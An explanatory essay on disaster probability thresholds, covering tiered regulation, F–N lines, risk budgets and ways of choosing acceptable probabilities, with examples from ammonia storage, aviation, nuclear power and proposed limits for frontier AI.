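# Disaster Probability Thresholds: Tiered Regulation and Who Sets the Limits

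## The idea and the terms it needs

A disaster probability threshold is the highest probability of a defined disaster, per stated unit of time or activity, that a community will accept. A community here means any group entitled to take part in setting the limit, whether a town, a region, a nation or all humanity. The community names the disaster, sets the threshold and applies stricter rules to an activity the higher its estimated probability of causing the disaster, up to banning the activity.

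Aviation has worked with such a limit for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such event in 114,155 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. Comparable limits for advanced AI are so far mostly proposals.

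In a hypothetical example of the rule, a port town must decide whether to allow a store for liquid ammonia, which turns to a poisonous gas when it escapes. The town defines the disaster as a release that kills 100 or more people, and it accepts a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per year. Before anyone applies for a licence, the town also writes down what an operator must do at each level of estimated probability.

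| Estimated probability of the disaster | Position against the limit | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000,000 per year | Far below it | Register the store and report leaks |
| 1 in 300,000 per year | Below it, but within a factor of ten | Also build a second containment wall, pay for an independent check of the estimate and run evacuation drills |
| 1 in 20,000 per year | Above it | Keep the store closed until a safer design brings the estimate under 1 in 100,000 |

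The town and the chemical are the same in every row, but the estimated risk differs, perhaps because the tank is larger or the valves are older, and the duties differ with it. Each row stands for a tier, a band of estimated risk with a fixed set of duties. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a similar scheme for AI systems with four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable.

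### Four decisions inside one rule

The town has made four decisions, and people can agree on one of them while they quarrel over another.

The cutoff of 100 deaths defined what counted as the disaster. With a cutoff of 10 deaths, the same store would have shown a higher probability, because every release that kills 100 people also kills 10, and many smaller ones do too. A store that passed might then have failed. Some rules for AI set only a severity cutoff, which leaves an inspector with no limit to compare a probability estimate with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes California's Senate Bill 53 as treating a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company policies, found a similar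 gap in one developer's document, which defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability limit.

The town also chose the acceptable number, 1 in 100,000. That figure expresses how much danger the residents will put up with, so it could not have come from measuring the tank. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for the statistical certification of AI systems, calls the acceptable failure rate δ and makes choosing it a separate public stage. Under this proposal, neither engineers nor companies that certify themselves can settle the value of δ.

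The town could have kept its limit while imposing much lighter or heavier duties on a store in the middle row. Two communities with the same limit can therefore regulate very differently, and an operator may care more about the containment wall than about the limit.

Finally, someone has to decide who makes each of these choices. In the example the town makes them all, but in practice a national ministry might set the number, the fire service might set the duties, and the operator's own engineers might produce the estimate. Caputo and colleagues call setting the levels an important political question, which frontier AI companies currently answer for themselves because no regulator has stepped in. Campos and colleagues would have regulators set the levels through democratically legitimate processes. In a 2024 survey that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*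 (2025) cites, between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such limits, though this does not settle which third parties.

### Hazard, risk and the judgement of risk

A hazard is a property, condition or state that can cause harm, such as high voltage or a dangerous pathogen. The ammonia in the tank is a hazard whether or not it ever escapes. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in deaths, injuries or money. Likelihood is how probable the harm is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk managers use the word as a synonym for probability, although statisticians give it a narrower technical meaning. In the safety standards that paper draws on, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and disaster thresholds concern risk in this sense. ISO 31000, a broader standard for organisations,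 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses.

Safety regulators also separate individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills one person in a given place, and societal risk is the yearly probability of a single event that kills many people. Suppose that 1,000 people live beside the store and each faces a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 of dying from it. That risk could come from small leaks that kill one person at a time, on average once a century, or from an explosion, expected once in 100,000 years, that kills all 1,000. Both cases have the same individual risk and the same average of 0.01 deaths per year, so a limit on individual risk alone would treat them the same. Their societal risk differs because only the explosion meets the town's definition of a disaster.

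Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk evaluation compares that estimate with criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Around 2000, a group of physicists did the analysis without the evaluation when they examined whether experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, could set off a global catastrophe. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that their revised paper put an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the risk under the relevant model. The physicists also deleted the word "comfortable" from their description of the bound and said that they would not attempt to define acceptable risk, which left open whether the collider should be switched on.

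The physicists' reticence fits a common view of how scientists and society should divide the work. According to the Open University's teaching material, scientists measure risks and present them clearly, with due caution about uncertainty. Society as a whole then decides what is tolerable, and no group has an automatic right to a greater say. The two roles overlap, though, because analysts also make value judgements when they estimate risks.

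### Acceptable and tolerable

Regulators distinguish between "acceptable" and "tolerable" risks, though the words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. A community takes an acceptable risk without asking for further action, but takes a tolerable risk only under conditions, above all that the operator keeps working to reduce it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) bases its approach on this distinction. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region and a region between them where risks are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator meets that condition once the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

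In the port town, a store at 1 in 5,000,000 is close to acceptable in this sense, since the town requires little beyond registration. A store at 1 in 300,000 is tolerable if it has a wall, an independent check and regular drills. The threshold of 1 in 100,000 is therefore the highest probability the town tolerates, and stores below it are not necessarily harmless. Acceptable and tolerable risks are easy to confuse here because the everyday sense of "accept" in "highest probability that a community will accept" covers both.

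### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Writers on AI policy apply "threshold" to three quantities: the risk itself, what a model can do, and how much computation was used to train it.

A risk threshold is a limit on risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. *Taking control* (2023) proposed that, before critical experiments, companies present evidence that their models keep the risk of human extinction below an acceptable threshold. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung gave the idea its first full statement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In their procedure, analysts start with a risk threshold and build risk models, which map the pathways from risk factors to harm. They use these to identify the capabilities at which a system would push the risk over the threshold, and the safety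 measures that would keep it under. Those capabilities become the capability thresholds, and when an AI model reaches one, its developer must apply the matching measures.

Campos and colleagues describe the middle steps of this procedure. They call the limit a "risk tolerance" and give an example: no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They tie this limit to measurable signs of danger, such as a model's performance on specific tasks, and of protection, such as the success rate of safeguards. Once a developer has fixed the tolerance and the danger level, the risk model gives the minimum protection required. To link tasks to harm, they suggest a structured survey in which experts estimate, for instance, which cybersecurity task a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an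 S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points.

Later authors use different terms. Ziosi and colleagues follow the international standards and write "risk acceptance criteria". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* emphasizes the level that nobody should cross. Jackson and colleagues discuss intolerable risk thresholds together with "red lines", a phrase with roots in the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Those treaties prohibit the weapons outright, so they don't need to specify a probability. By contrast, a disaster probability threshold is a risk threshold that fixes a severity and caps the probability of reaching it.

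A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do. It is used as a proxy for risk, but it leaves out a good deal. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. A model that can find flaws in software poses a different level of risk when only a few vetted defenders have it than when anyone can download it, although its capability is the same. However, capability tests are relatively simple to run, as Caputo and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't require uncertain estimates of likelihood and severity. Most company policies rely on them.

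Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is one step further from harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two legal examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶. Developers can calculate training compute before they train a model, which makes it a convenient trigger for scrutiny, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm.

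One scheme can combine capability, risk and compute thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) applies a capability test, sorting systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. If a system is strong in two of them, the company must submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, and national authorities must approve it. This is a risk threshold, though the proposal does not specify the number. It prohibits any system above a compute threshold of 10²⁷ training operations until states agree to lift the cap.

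### Why fix a number, and why hesitate

One reason to use numbers is consistency, since they let a community compare how it treats different dangers. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* made such a comparison for the collider. According to the paper, British radiation policy does not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than five, so a policy that scaled with the number of deaths would cap the yearly risk of killing everyone at about 10⁻¹⁵. The paper argues for a limit far below even that, because people are more averse to a single vast loss than to many small ones. No experiment could demonstrate a probability that small, so the figure is hard to use as a working limit. But the comparison shows how far apart the standards were, since the physicists' ceiling of one in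 100,000 was about ten orders of magnitude above 10⁻¹⁵, before any correction for the period it covered. Consistency does not require the same number for every hazard. The 1992 British document on nuclear risk, available from the country's nuclear regulator, ONR, allows that some hazards are more readily acceptable than others and insists only that the limits always be clear.

A threshold set in advance is also hard to change once the results are in. A company that has spent heavily on a system has a strong motive to find its risk acceptable, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung list protection against such motivated reasoning as an advantage of risk thresholds. AI developers often measure marginal risk instead, which is the increase over a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline can drift upwards while each step looks small.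 If each release may add 10% to the risk of the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 without anyone having approved that total. A fixed limit would stop the increase at some point.

The remaining argument is public accountability. A developer that states no limit still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses to pay for, but Campos and colleagues observe that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Residents who know that their town's limit is 1 in 100,000 can object that it is too high, or ask why the inspector let a store open with a risk of 1 in 20,000. Caputo and colleagues add that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies, which nobody can total while each company describes its share in different terms.

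The most obvious doubt is whether the estimates are precise enough to use. If honest experts' estimates of the ammonia store's risk range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, they cover every row of the town's table, and whoever picks a number from that range decides which row applies. Caputo and colleagues concede that the error bars are unacceptably large for some AI risks, and for those they would sort systems by described scenarios instead. They also doubt that damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment will ever fit a probability scale.

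Critics of AI regulation also argue that it is illegitimate for the state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An article in Lawfare attributes this principle to the commentators behind *AI Snake Oil* and replies that, taken seriously, it would rule out much existing law. The article also rejects waiting until someone has quantified catastrophic risks precisely. This reply succeeds as a defence of regulating under uncertainty, but it gives less support to numerical limits, since a government could act on the same uncertain evidence with a licensing rule that contains no probability.

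A cap on probability also ignores the benefits of the activity. The town's limit is the same for a store that supplies fertiliser to a whole region as for one that serves a single ice rink. Caputo and colleagues accept that the benefits of an AI system may sometimes justify some added risk, but they think those benefits are currently too hard to estimate for regulators to weigh them against the harms.

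The public may also have no settled view on which to base a threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* contrasts AI with aviation and medicines, where the accepted figures rested on expert consensus and long records of accidents or trials. AI systems are now entering work that people used to do by instinct, such as emergency response and triage. No society has agreed on an acceptable failure rate for that work, so whoever sets the threshold would have to build agreement first.

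## What counts as a disaster, and probability per what

A limit of "one in a million" is incomplete unless it specifies the event, the period and the activity. Suppose the event is a fatal crash. If the limit applies per flight hour, a fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year could have 30 fatal crashes a year and still comply. If it applies per year to the whole fleet, it allows an average of one crash in a million years. The choice of event matters just as much. A limit of one in a million a year on each person's risk of death would allow an average of five deaths a year in a city of five million. The same limit on accidents that kill 100 people at once would make them so rare that the city would probably never have one.

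The Open University warns that a one-in-a-million risk figure is an upper bound, so the actual risk is probably much lower and may be zero.

### Units in use

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several industries. The table lists some of them, along with a limit for cancer-causing chemicals from the Dutch public health institute (RIVM, 2018) and a figure that an interviewer attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton.

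| Unit | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Per person per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | One individual's death from the hazard, in many industries |
| Per plant per year | 1 in 10,000 | Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant |
| Per flight hour | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Aircraft failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, United States |
| Per launch | 1 in 10,000 | Debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket, United States |
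| Per lifetime | 1 in 10,000 | Death from a cancer-causing chemical, Netherlands |
| Per decision | 3 in 1,000,000 | Global catastrophe from atomic bomb tests |

RIVM also states the Dutch limit as one in a million per year, though the lifetime figure looks a hundred times looser than the limit in the top row. That conversion assumes a life of about 100 years. Over a 70-year lifetime, one in a million per year comes to 7 in 100,000. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook chapter, converts yearly risks into lost life expectancy. Constant exposure to a risk of one in a million per year shortens an average person's life by about one day, while one in 1,000 per year shortens it by more than three years.

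Limits per flight hour or per plant do not cap the total risk. If airlines double their flights, the expected number of crashes doubles, even though every aircraft still complies. A limit per decision has the same weakness because it does not restrict how many such decisions people make. Compton's figure is an example of this kind of limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts his reported statement that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. The paper finds no calculation that could have produced the number, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up on the spot.

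A limit per activity also needs a rule for where one activity ends and the next begins. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a single activity can be everything one company controls within a site boundary, a whole cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Without such a rule, the owner of the port town's ammonia store could split it into five companies with one tank each and claim the full limit five times. Splitting up the accident scenarios has a similar effect. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that checking each event on its own ignores how the scenarios add up to the total risk. American launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which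 kept the permitted total roughly the same.

For AI, the activity includes how a developer releases the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's estimated harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher when anyone can download and modify the model. A limit also needs a geographic boundary. The US nuclear regulator counts people within 50 miles of a plant for its societal limit, but Koessler and colleagues doubt that any such radius would suit AI, because companies offer their services worldwide.

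### How small probabilities accumulate

Suppose a disaster has probability p each year and the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p at 1 in 1,000 and T at 80 years, this gives 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 7.7%. A child born beside such a hazard has roughly a 1 in 13 chance of seeing the disaster by the age of 80. When the result is small, multiplying p by T is close enough (here it gives 8%). Over 1,000 years, however, it gives 100%, while the true figure is about 63%. The port town's limit of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 0.08% over 80 years.

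Experts have got this wrong in print. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of the Brookhaven collider destroying the Earth was at most 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years, and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. *A critical look* points out that the bound does not imply this. There are 50 million ten-year runs in 500 million years, and if each carried the full 2 in 100 million risk, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

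The formula can also convert a long-term forecast into a yearly rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses it on forecasts of human extinction from engineered pandemics. The forecasts of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, convert to 0.00016% a year, and those of domain experts to 0.02286%, about 140 times as much. The calculation assumes that the risk is zero until a dangerous period begins and constant from then on. A later start would spread the same total risk over fewer years and raise the yearly figure, so a community that compares the figure with a yearly limit should check which start date was assumed.

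Independence between years is a fair assumption for a tank whose valves the operator keeps replacing, but it fits Compton's case badly. Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere depended on physics that was the same for every test, so one harmless explosion was strong evidence that the next one of the same kind would be harmless too. Ten such tests would therefore have carried far less than ten times the risk of one.

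### Sharing a risk budget

A risk budget sets the total acceptable probability of a disaster, then divides it among the activities that could cause one. Suppose a community accepts a one-in-a-million probability per year that at least one AI developer causes a defined disaster, and there are ten developers whose failures are independent. If each gets an equal share q, then 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ must be at most one in a million, so q can be at most about one in 10 million. A single developer with a one-in-a-million probability would use up the whole budget. If ten more developers enter the market, each share halves, unless the regulator has kept a reserve for newcomers.

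Dutch chemicals policy has figures that would fit such a budget. RIVM describes a "negligible" level at 1% of the maximum, which for cancer-causing substances is a risk of one in 100 million a year. A person could be exposed to a hundred substances at that level before their combined risk reached one in a million a year.

Correlation between failures changes the chance that at least one will happen. Ten developers might train their models by the same method and share a flaw that makes all ten models fail at once. If they only ever fail together, that chance is one in 10 million rather than one in a million. Adding up the shares never understates the chance of at least one failure, so the equal split remains safe by that measure. But the disaster itself may be much worse. Ten simultaneous failures could overwhelm emergency services that would have coped with one, and ten accidents that each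 fall below the severity cutoff could together pass it.

The effect reverses when a disaster requires several safeguards to fail together. If the port town's tank and its outer wall each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. The possibility of an earthquake that cracks both could push that figure towards 1 in 1,000. This problem also affects models of AI risk. Anterola and colleagues treat a cyberattack as a chain of phases and multiply the chances of success at each one, but they acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between phases. An attacker skilled enough to get through the early phases is probably better than average at the later ones.

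### F–N lines

A single threshold covers one size of disaster. To cover every size, regulators draw an F–N line, which limits the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people:

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

TU Delft defines such a criterion by a base point C, which is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person; a slope a, which determines how fast the limit falls as deaths rise; and cut-offs, which restrict the probabilities or death tolls.

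The exponent a measures how much a community dislikes large accidents beyond the number of people they kill. When a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, so the permitted frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is the same for accidents of every size. When a is 2, that accident must be a hundred times as rare, so the community accepts fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

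The Dutch guide value for sites with dangerous substances is 10⁻³/N². Municipalities had to consider it but could exceed it. Britain's HSE instead proposes a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A line of slope 1 through that point has C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the limit is 0.01/N.

| Deaths (N or more) | Dutch guide value, 10⁻³/N² | British point with slope 1, 0.01/N |
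|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 8 billion | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |

The port town's limit of 1 in 100,000 for 100 deaths would be ten times stricter than the British limit and a hundred times looser than the Dutch one. Real limits vary even more widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the annual probability that regulators call unacceptable for 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in 10,000, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in a billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

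Whether the slope a should exceed 1 is disputed. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, explains that a steep line favours designs with less potential for large accidents, but questions the merits of the Dutch line because it is so restrictive. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE assumed a slope of 1 and preferred to judge sites by expected deaths, because research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents. Such aversion may lead a community to spend heavily on preventing one accident with 1,000 deaths when the same money could have prevented more than 1,000 deaths in small accidents. Defenders of aversion can reply that a large accident also destroys a town's institutions and its trust in government, which a count of deaths leaves out.

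### Extending the lines to extinction

The bottom row of the table applies formulas that regulators wrote for chemical plants to the death of the whole human population. The two lines differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at eight billion deaths, almost entirely because one has an exponent of 2 and the other 1. The anchor point also matters. *A critical look* derived a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year from British radiation policy. That limit also tightens in proportion to deaths, but it is roughly a thousand times stricter than the line through HSE's point.

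HSE itself gives grounds for rejecting the extrapolation. It applies its criterion directly only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. A figure that may not carry over from a chemical plant to a dam can hardly set the limit for risks to the whole human species. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on risk regulation, objects to uniform criteria even for ordinary hazards. It argues that societal risk limits concern efficiency, so they should differ where the cost of reducing risk is far from the average. By that reasoning, a limit based on the cost of making industrial plants safer should not be applied to a collider or an AI system.

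Even without extrapolation, however, a line that stops at 1,000 deaths still covers extinction, because F counts events that kill N or more people. On the British line, the limit at 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. Anyone who thinks this is too high for extinction already believes that the limit should keep falling beyond that point. The collider argument in *A critical look* likewise implies a slope of at least 1, because it treats N deaths as at least N times as bad as one. Extrapolation can show that an extinction limit is inconsistent with a community's other limits, but it is a poor way to find the limit, because the result depends heavily on an exponent that nobody chose with extinction in mind.

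*The Alignment Trap* (2025) takes the extrapolation further. It applies an F–N line to AI and concludes that as systems become more capable and the possible harm grows, the acceptable probability of catastrophe tends to zero. That would follow if the possible harm had no upper limit. If harm means deaths among people now alive, it cannot exceed about eight billion, so the acceptable probability on the slope-1 line never falls below 1.25 × 10⁻¹². *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues from the natural occurrence of similar particle collisions that the yearly risk of an accelerator destroying the planet is at most 10⁻¹², which would meet that standard. The same bound is more than ten orders of magnitude too weak to show compliance with the Dutch line.

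All of this treats extinction as a very large death toll. An F–N line sets nearly the same limit for the death of all eight billion people as for the death of 7.9 billion. With a slope of 1, the two limits differ by about 1%. *A critical look* raises the question of whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, if the planet stayed fit for life.

People who answer yes usually have future generations in mind, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. The paper's rough estimate assumes a population of ten billion, lives of 100 years and another billion years on Earth, which makes 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting them lowers its acceptable probability from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. The Dutch line gives a similar figure for eight billion deaths, but it does so because it includes an aversion to large accidents, and it gives future lives no weight. If future lives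 count, extinction should have its own definition and threshold.

People who see no need for a separate extinction threshold can argue that those who are never born lose nothing, and that everyone who dies is already counted. Extinction is then the largest death toll on the same scale. *A critical look* leans towards counting future lives but concedes that this raises difficulties, and considers the public debate too thin to show which view prevails. HSE likewise finds no agreed weight for the fear of irreversible harm to future generations. A community that does set a separate threshold must also define extinction. The forecasts behind *The Returns to Science* define it as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, so an event could count as extinction even if a few thousand people survived.

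### Harms that strain the definition

F–N lines are poorly suited to slow harms because they count deaths from a single event. Suppose the port town's store held a solvent instead of ammonia, and one leak into the groundwater caused 150 cancer deaths over 30 years. The leak kills more than 100 people, but only about five a year. It is a disaster if the town counts every death that eventually follows from a release, but not if it counts only deaths within 12 months. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 12-month window would suit the business cycle of AI companies but exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Counting all eventual deaths would cover such a weapon, but inspectors would then have to estimate consequences decades ahead. Harm that builds up without any identifiable release needs a different measure, such as total deaths over a rolling ten-year period.

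A death count also misses an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems if nobody dies, because such an event has N = 0 on an F–N line. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses broader definitions, in which a catastrophic risk can involve several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order, and an existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions could cover a loss of control without deaths, but neither identifies the exact event whose probability an analyst should estimate. The community could specify something observable, such as no government or company being able to shut down or replace the systems that run its power grid for five years. That event would be easier to recognise, but calling it irreversible would still require a judgement about what happens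 after the five years. Gradual loss of control has both this difficulty and that of slow harms. Chin treats it separately from sudden loss of control, which AI companies typically base their capability assessments on.

The hardest cases for a regulator may be disasters with many causes, to which each activity contributes a little. Koessler and colleagues start with the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They consider this too broad because it includes a vast number of marginal contributions, and suggest counting only harm that stems directly from developing, deploying or using the system. That would include an attack by a malicious user but not harm to workers displaced by AI. The but-for test can also be too narrow. If an attacker could have used either of two equally capable models, removing just one would not have prevented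 the harm, so neither model counts as a cause.

Another approach is to measure the risk each activity adds. Koessler and colleagues insist on absolute figures, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anterola and colleagues calculate added harm for cybercrime. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI assistance. They estimate baseline worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with an uncertainty range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised damage by 1% from the central estimate would add $5 billion a year, possibly without causing any single incident large enough to count as a disaster. A limit on expected harm would capture that increase, but it would treat a thousand small thefts the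 same as one ruinous attack if the total damage were equal.

Added risk is also hard to divide when causes interact. Suppose one model can write malware and another can find targets, and each is harmless without the other. The model that comes second appears to add all the risk, so its developer could breach the threshold while the first developer complies, even though the attack needs both models. A community that uses added risk therefore needs a rule for dividing joint risk between developers, or a budget that covers them together.

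## How an acceptable probability could be chosen

The port town simply picked 1 in 100,000. A real council would have to defend its number, which it could choose in four ways. It could infer the limit from risks that people already run, ask people what they would accept, copy a limit from another industry, or weigh the cost of extra safety against the damage it prevents. Each method depends on assumptions that a resident could reasonably reject.

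### Risks people already run

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on commercial nuclear power, proposed to infer acceptable risk from past behaviour. This approach, which economists call revealed preference, assumes that society has found a tolerable balance of risk and benefit for familiar activities by trial and error. Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year. He took the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing, to be what people spent on it, and the benefit of one they could not avoid, such as using electric power, to be its contribution to their income.

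Starr concluded that the public tolerates about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The residents beside the port town's ammonia store did not choose its risk, so by Starr's figures the store should be about 1,000 times safer for them than a sport that benefits them equally.

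Starr also proposed figures for nuclear power, which Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) quote in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. His upper bound was a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, which he equated with the normal risks of daily life. His design target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards impose on everyone. A regulator who accepted both figures would still have to choose a probability between them, and they differ by a factor of 10,000.

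The method assumes that people knew the dangers they accepted. Shipyard workers who handled asbestos in the 1940s mostly did not, so their deaths don't show that they tolerated the risk. The method also assumes that people had alternatives. A miner in a town with one employer may know the risks and take the job because there is no other. Even free and informed choices can be a poor basis for a limit, because the limit would preserve dangers that earlier governments could have reduced but didn't.

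Analysts have almost no behaviour to study when estimating what probability of extinction people would accept. Governments have kept large nuclear arsenals for decades, but this is weak evidence that people accept some risk of global catastrophe, because few citizens had any say in the policy and nobody knew the probability.

### Asking people directly

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried the alternative, expressed preference, in 1978. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and asked them to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, bicycles and food colouring. The participants also judged whether each risk was acceptable at its current level and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to become. They then rated the risks on nine qualities, such as whether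 people take the risk voluntarily, how well science understands it and whether it kills many people at once.

The participants considered most current risks too high, which counts against Starr's premise that society has already found an acceptable balance. Their ratings of existing risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit, but the level of risk they called acceptable rose with benefit, as Starr had supposed. The nine qualities reduced to two underlying dimensions, which helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. A single limit for all hazards would therefore miss distinctions that matter to people, such as whether a danger is new or familiar.

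A sample of 76 civic-minded Americans does not represent a country, but a larger survey would fix that. A harder problem is that people may not have a settled preference for the questionnaire to record. Few people could explain why they accept a probability of 1 in 100,000 but reject 1 in 10,000, and their answers may depend on how the question presents the numbers. Respondents also don't bear the expense of the safety they ask for, and someone who wants cars to be ten times safer may change their mind on seeing the price. Finally, "ten times safer" is a multiple of a risk that the respondent may have misjudged, so it does not translate directly into a probability.

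### Borrowing a limit from another industry

A regulator who distrusts both behaviour and surveys as guides to acceptable risk can start from limits that other regulators already enforce. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They chose these sectors because AI could cause irreversible, large-scale harm that is difficult to predict and could cross borders. They concede that no other sector resembles advanced AI in every key respect.

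According to Behrens and Özcan, operators of American reactors must show that the probability of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter. The US nuclear regulator's 1986 safety goals instead tied the limit to the dangers people already faced. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. At American death rates of the time, this came to about 5 in 10 million per person per year for accidents and 2 in a million for cancer.

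A community could apply the same proportional rule to extinction. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction per year, the chance of surviving that long would have been only about 14%, so the natural risk is probably lower. Setting the limit at 0.1% of that ceiling gives 1 in 100 million per year. The inference is open to doubt, since only a species that survived could make it. The 0.1% is also a choice, and the existence of a natural risk does not obviously justify adding to it.

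The aviation figure came from accident records. Regulators began with a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems, so regulators aimed for at most one accident per ten million hours from all such failures together. They then made the rough assumption that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure. Dividing the target equally among them gives each kind a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

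The next table converts these standards into the yearly limit each would imply for an AI disaster. The aviation rows assume a single system in constant operation.

| Standard | Yearly limit if a regulator applied it to AI |
|---|---|
| All system failures on one aircraft | About 1 in 1,140 |
| Core damage, US reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Core damage, French reactor | 1 in 100,000 |
| One kind of catastrophic failure on one aircraft | About 1 in 114,000 |
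| Large radioactive release, US reactor | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% of a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

The loosest limit is almost 90,000 times the strictest, and even the two figures from aviation differ by a factor of 100, so anyone who wants a particular answer can probably find an industry that supports it.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI models in defence and other safety-critical systems must meet the limits that already apply there. This makes sense when the AI is a component. If software helps fly an aircraft, its failures cause the same crashes as a broken hydraulic line, so it can share the same risk budget. They also reject average human performance as a substitute standard, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

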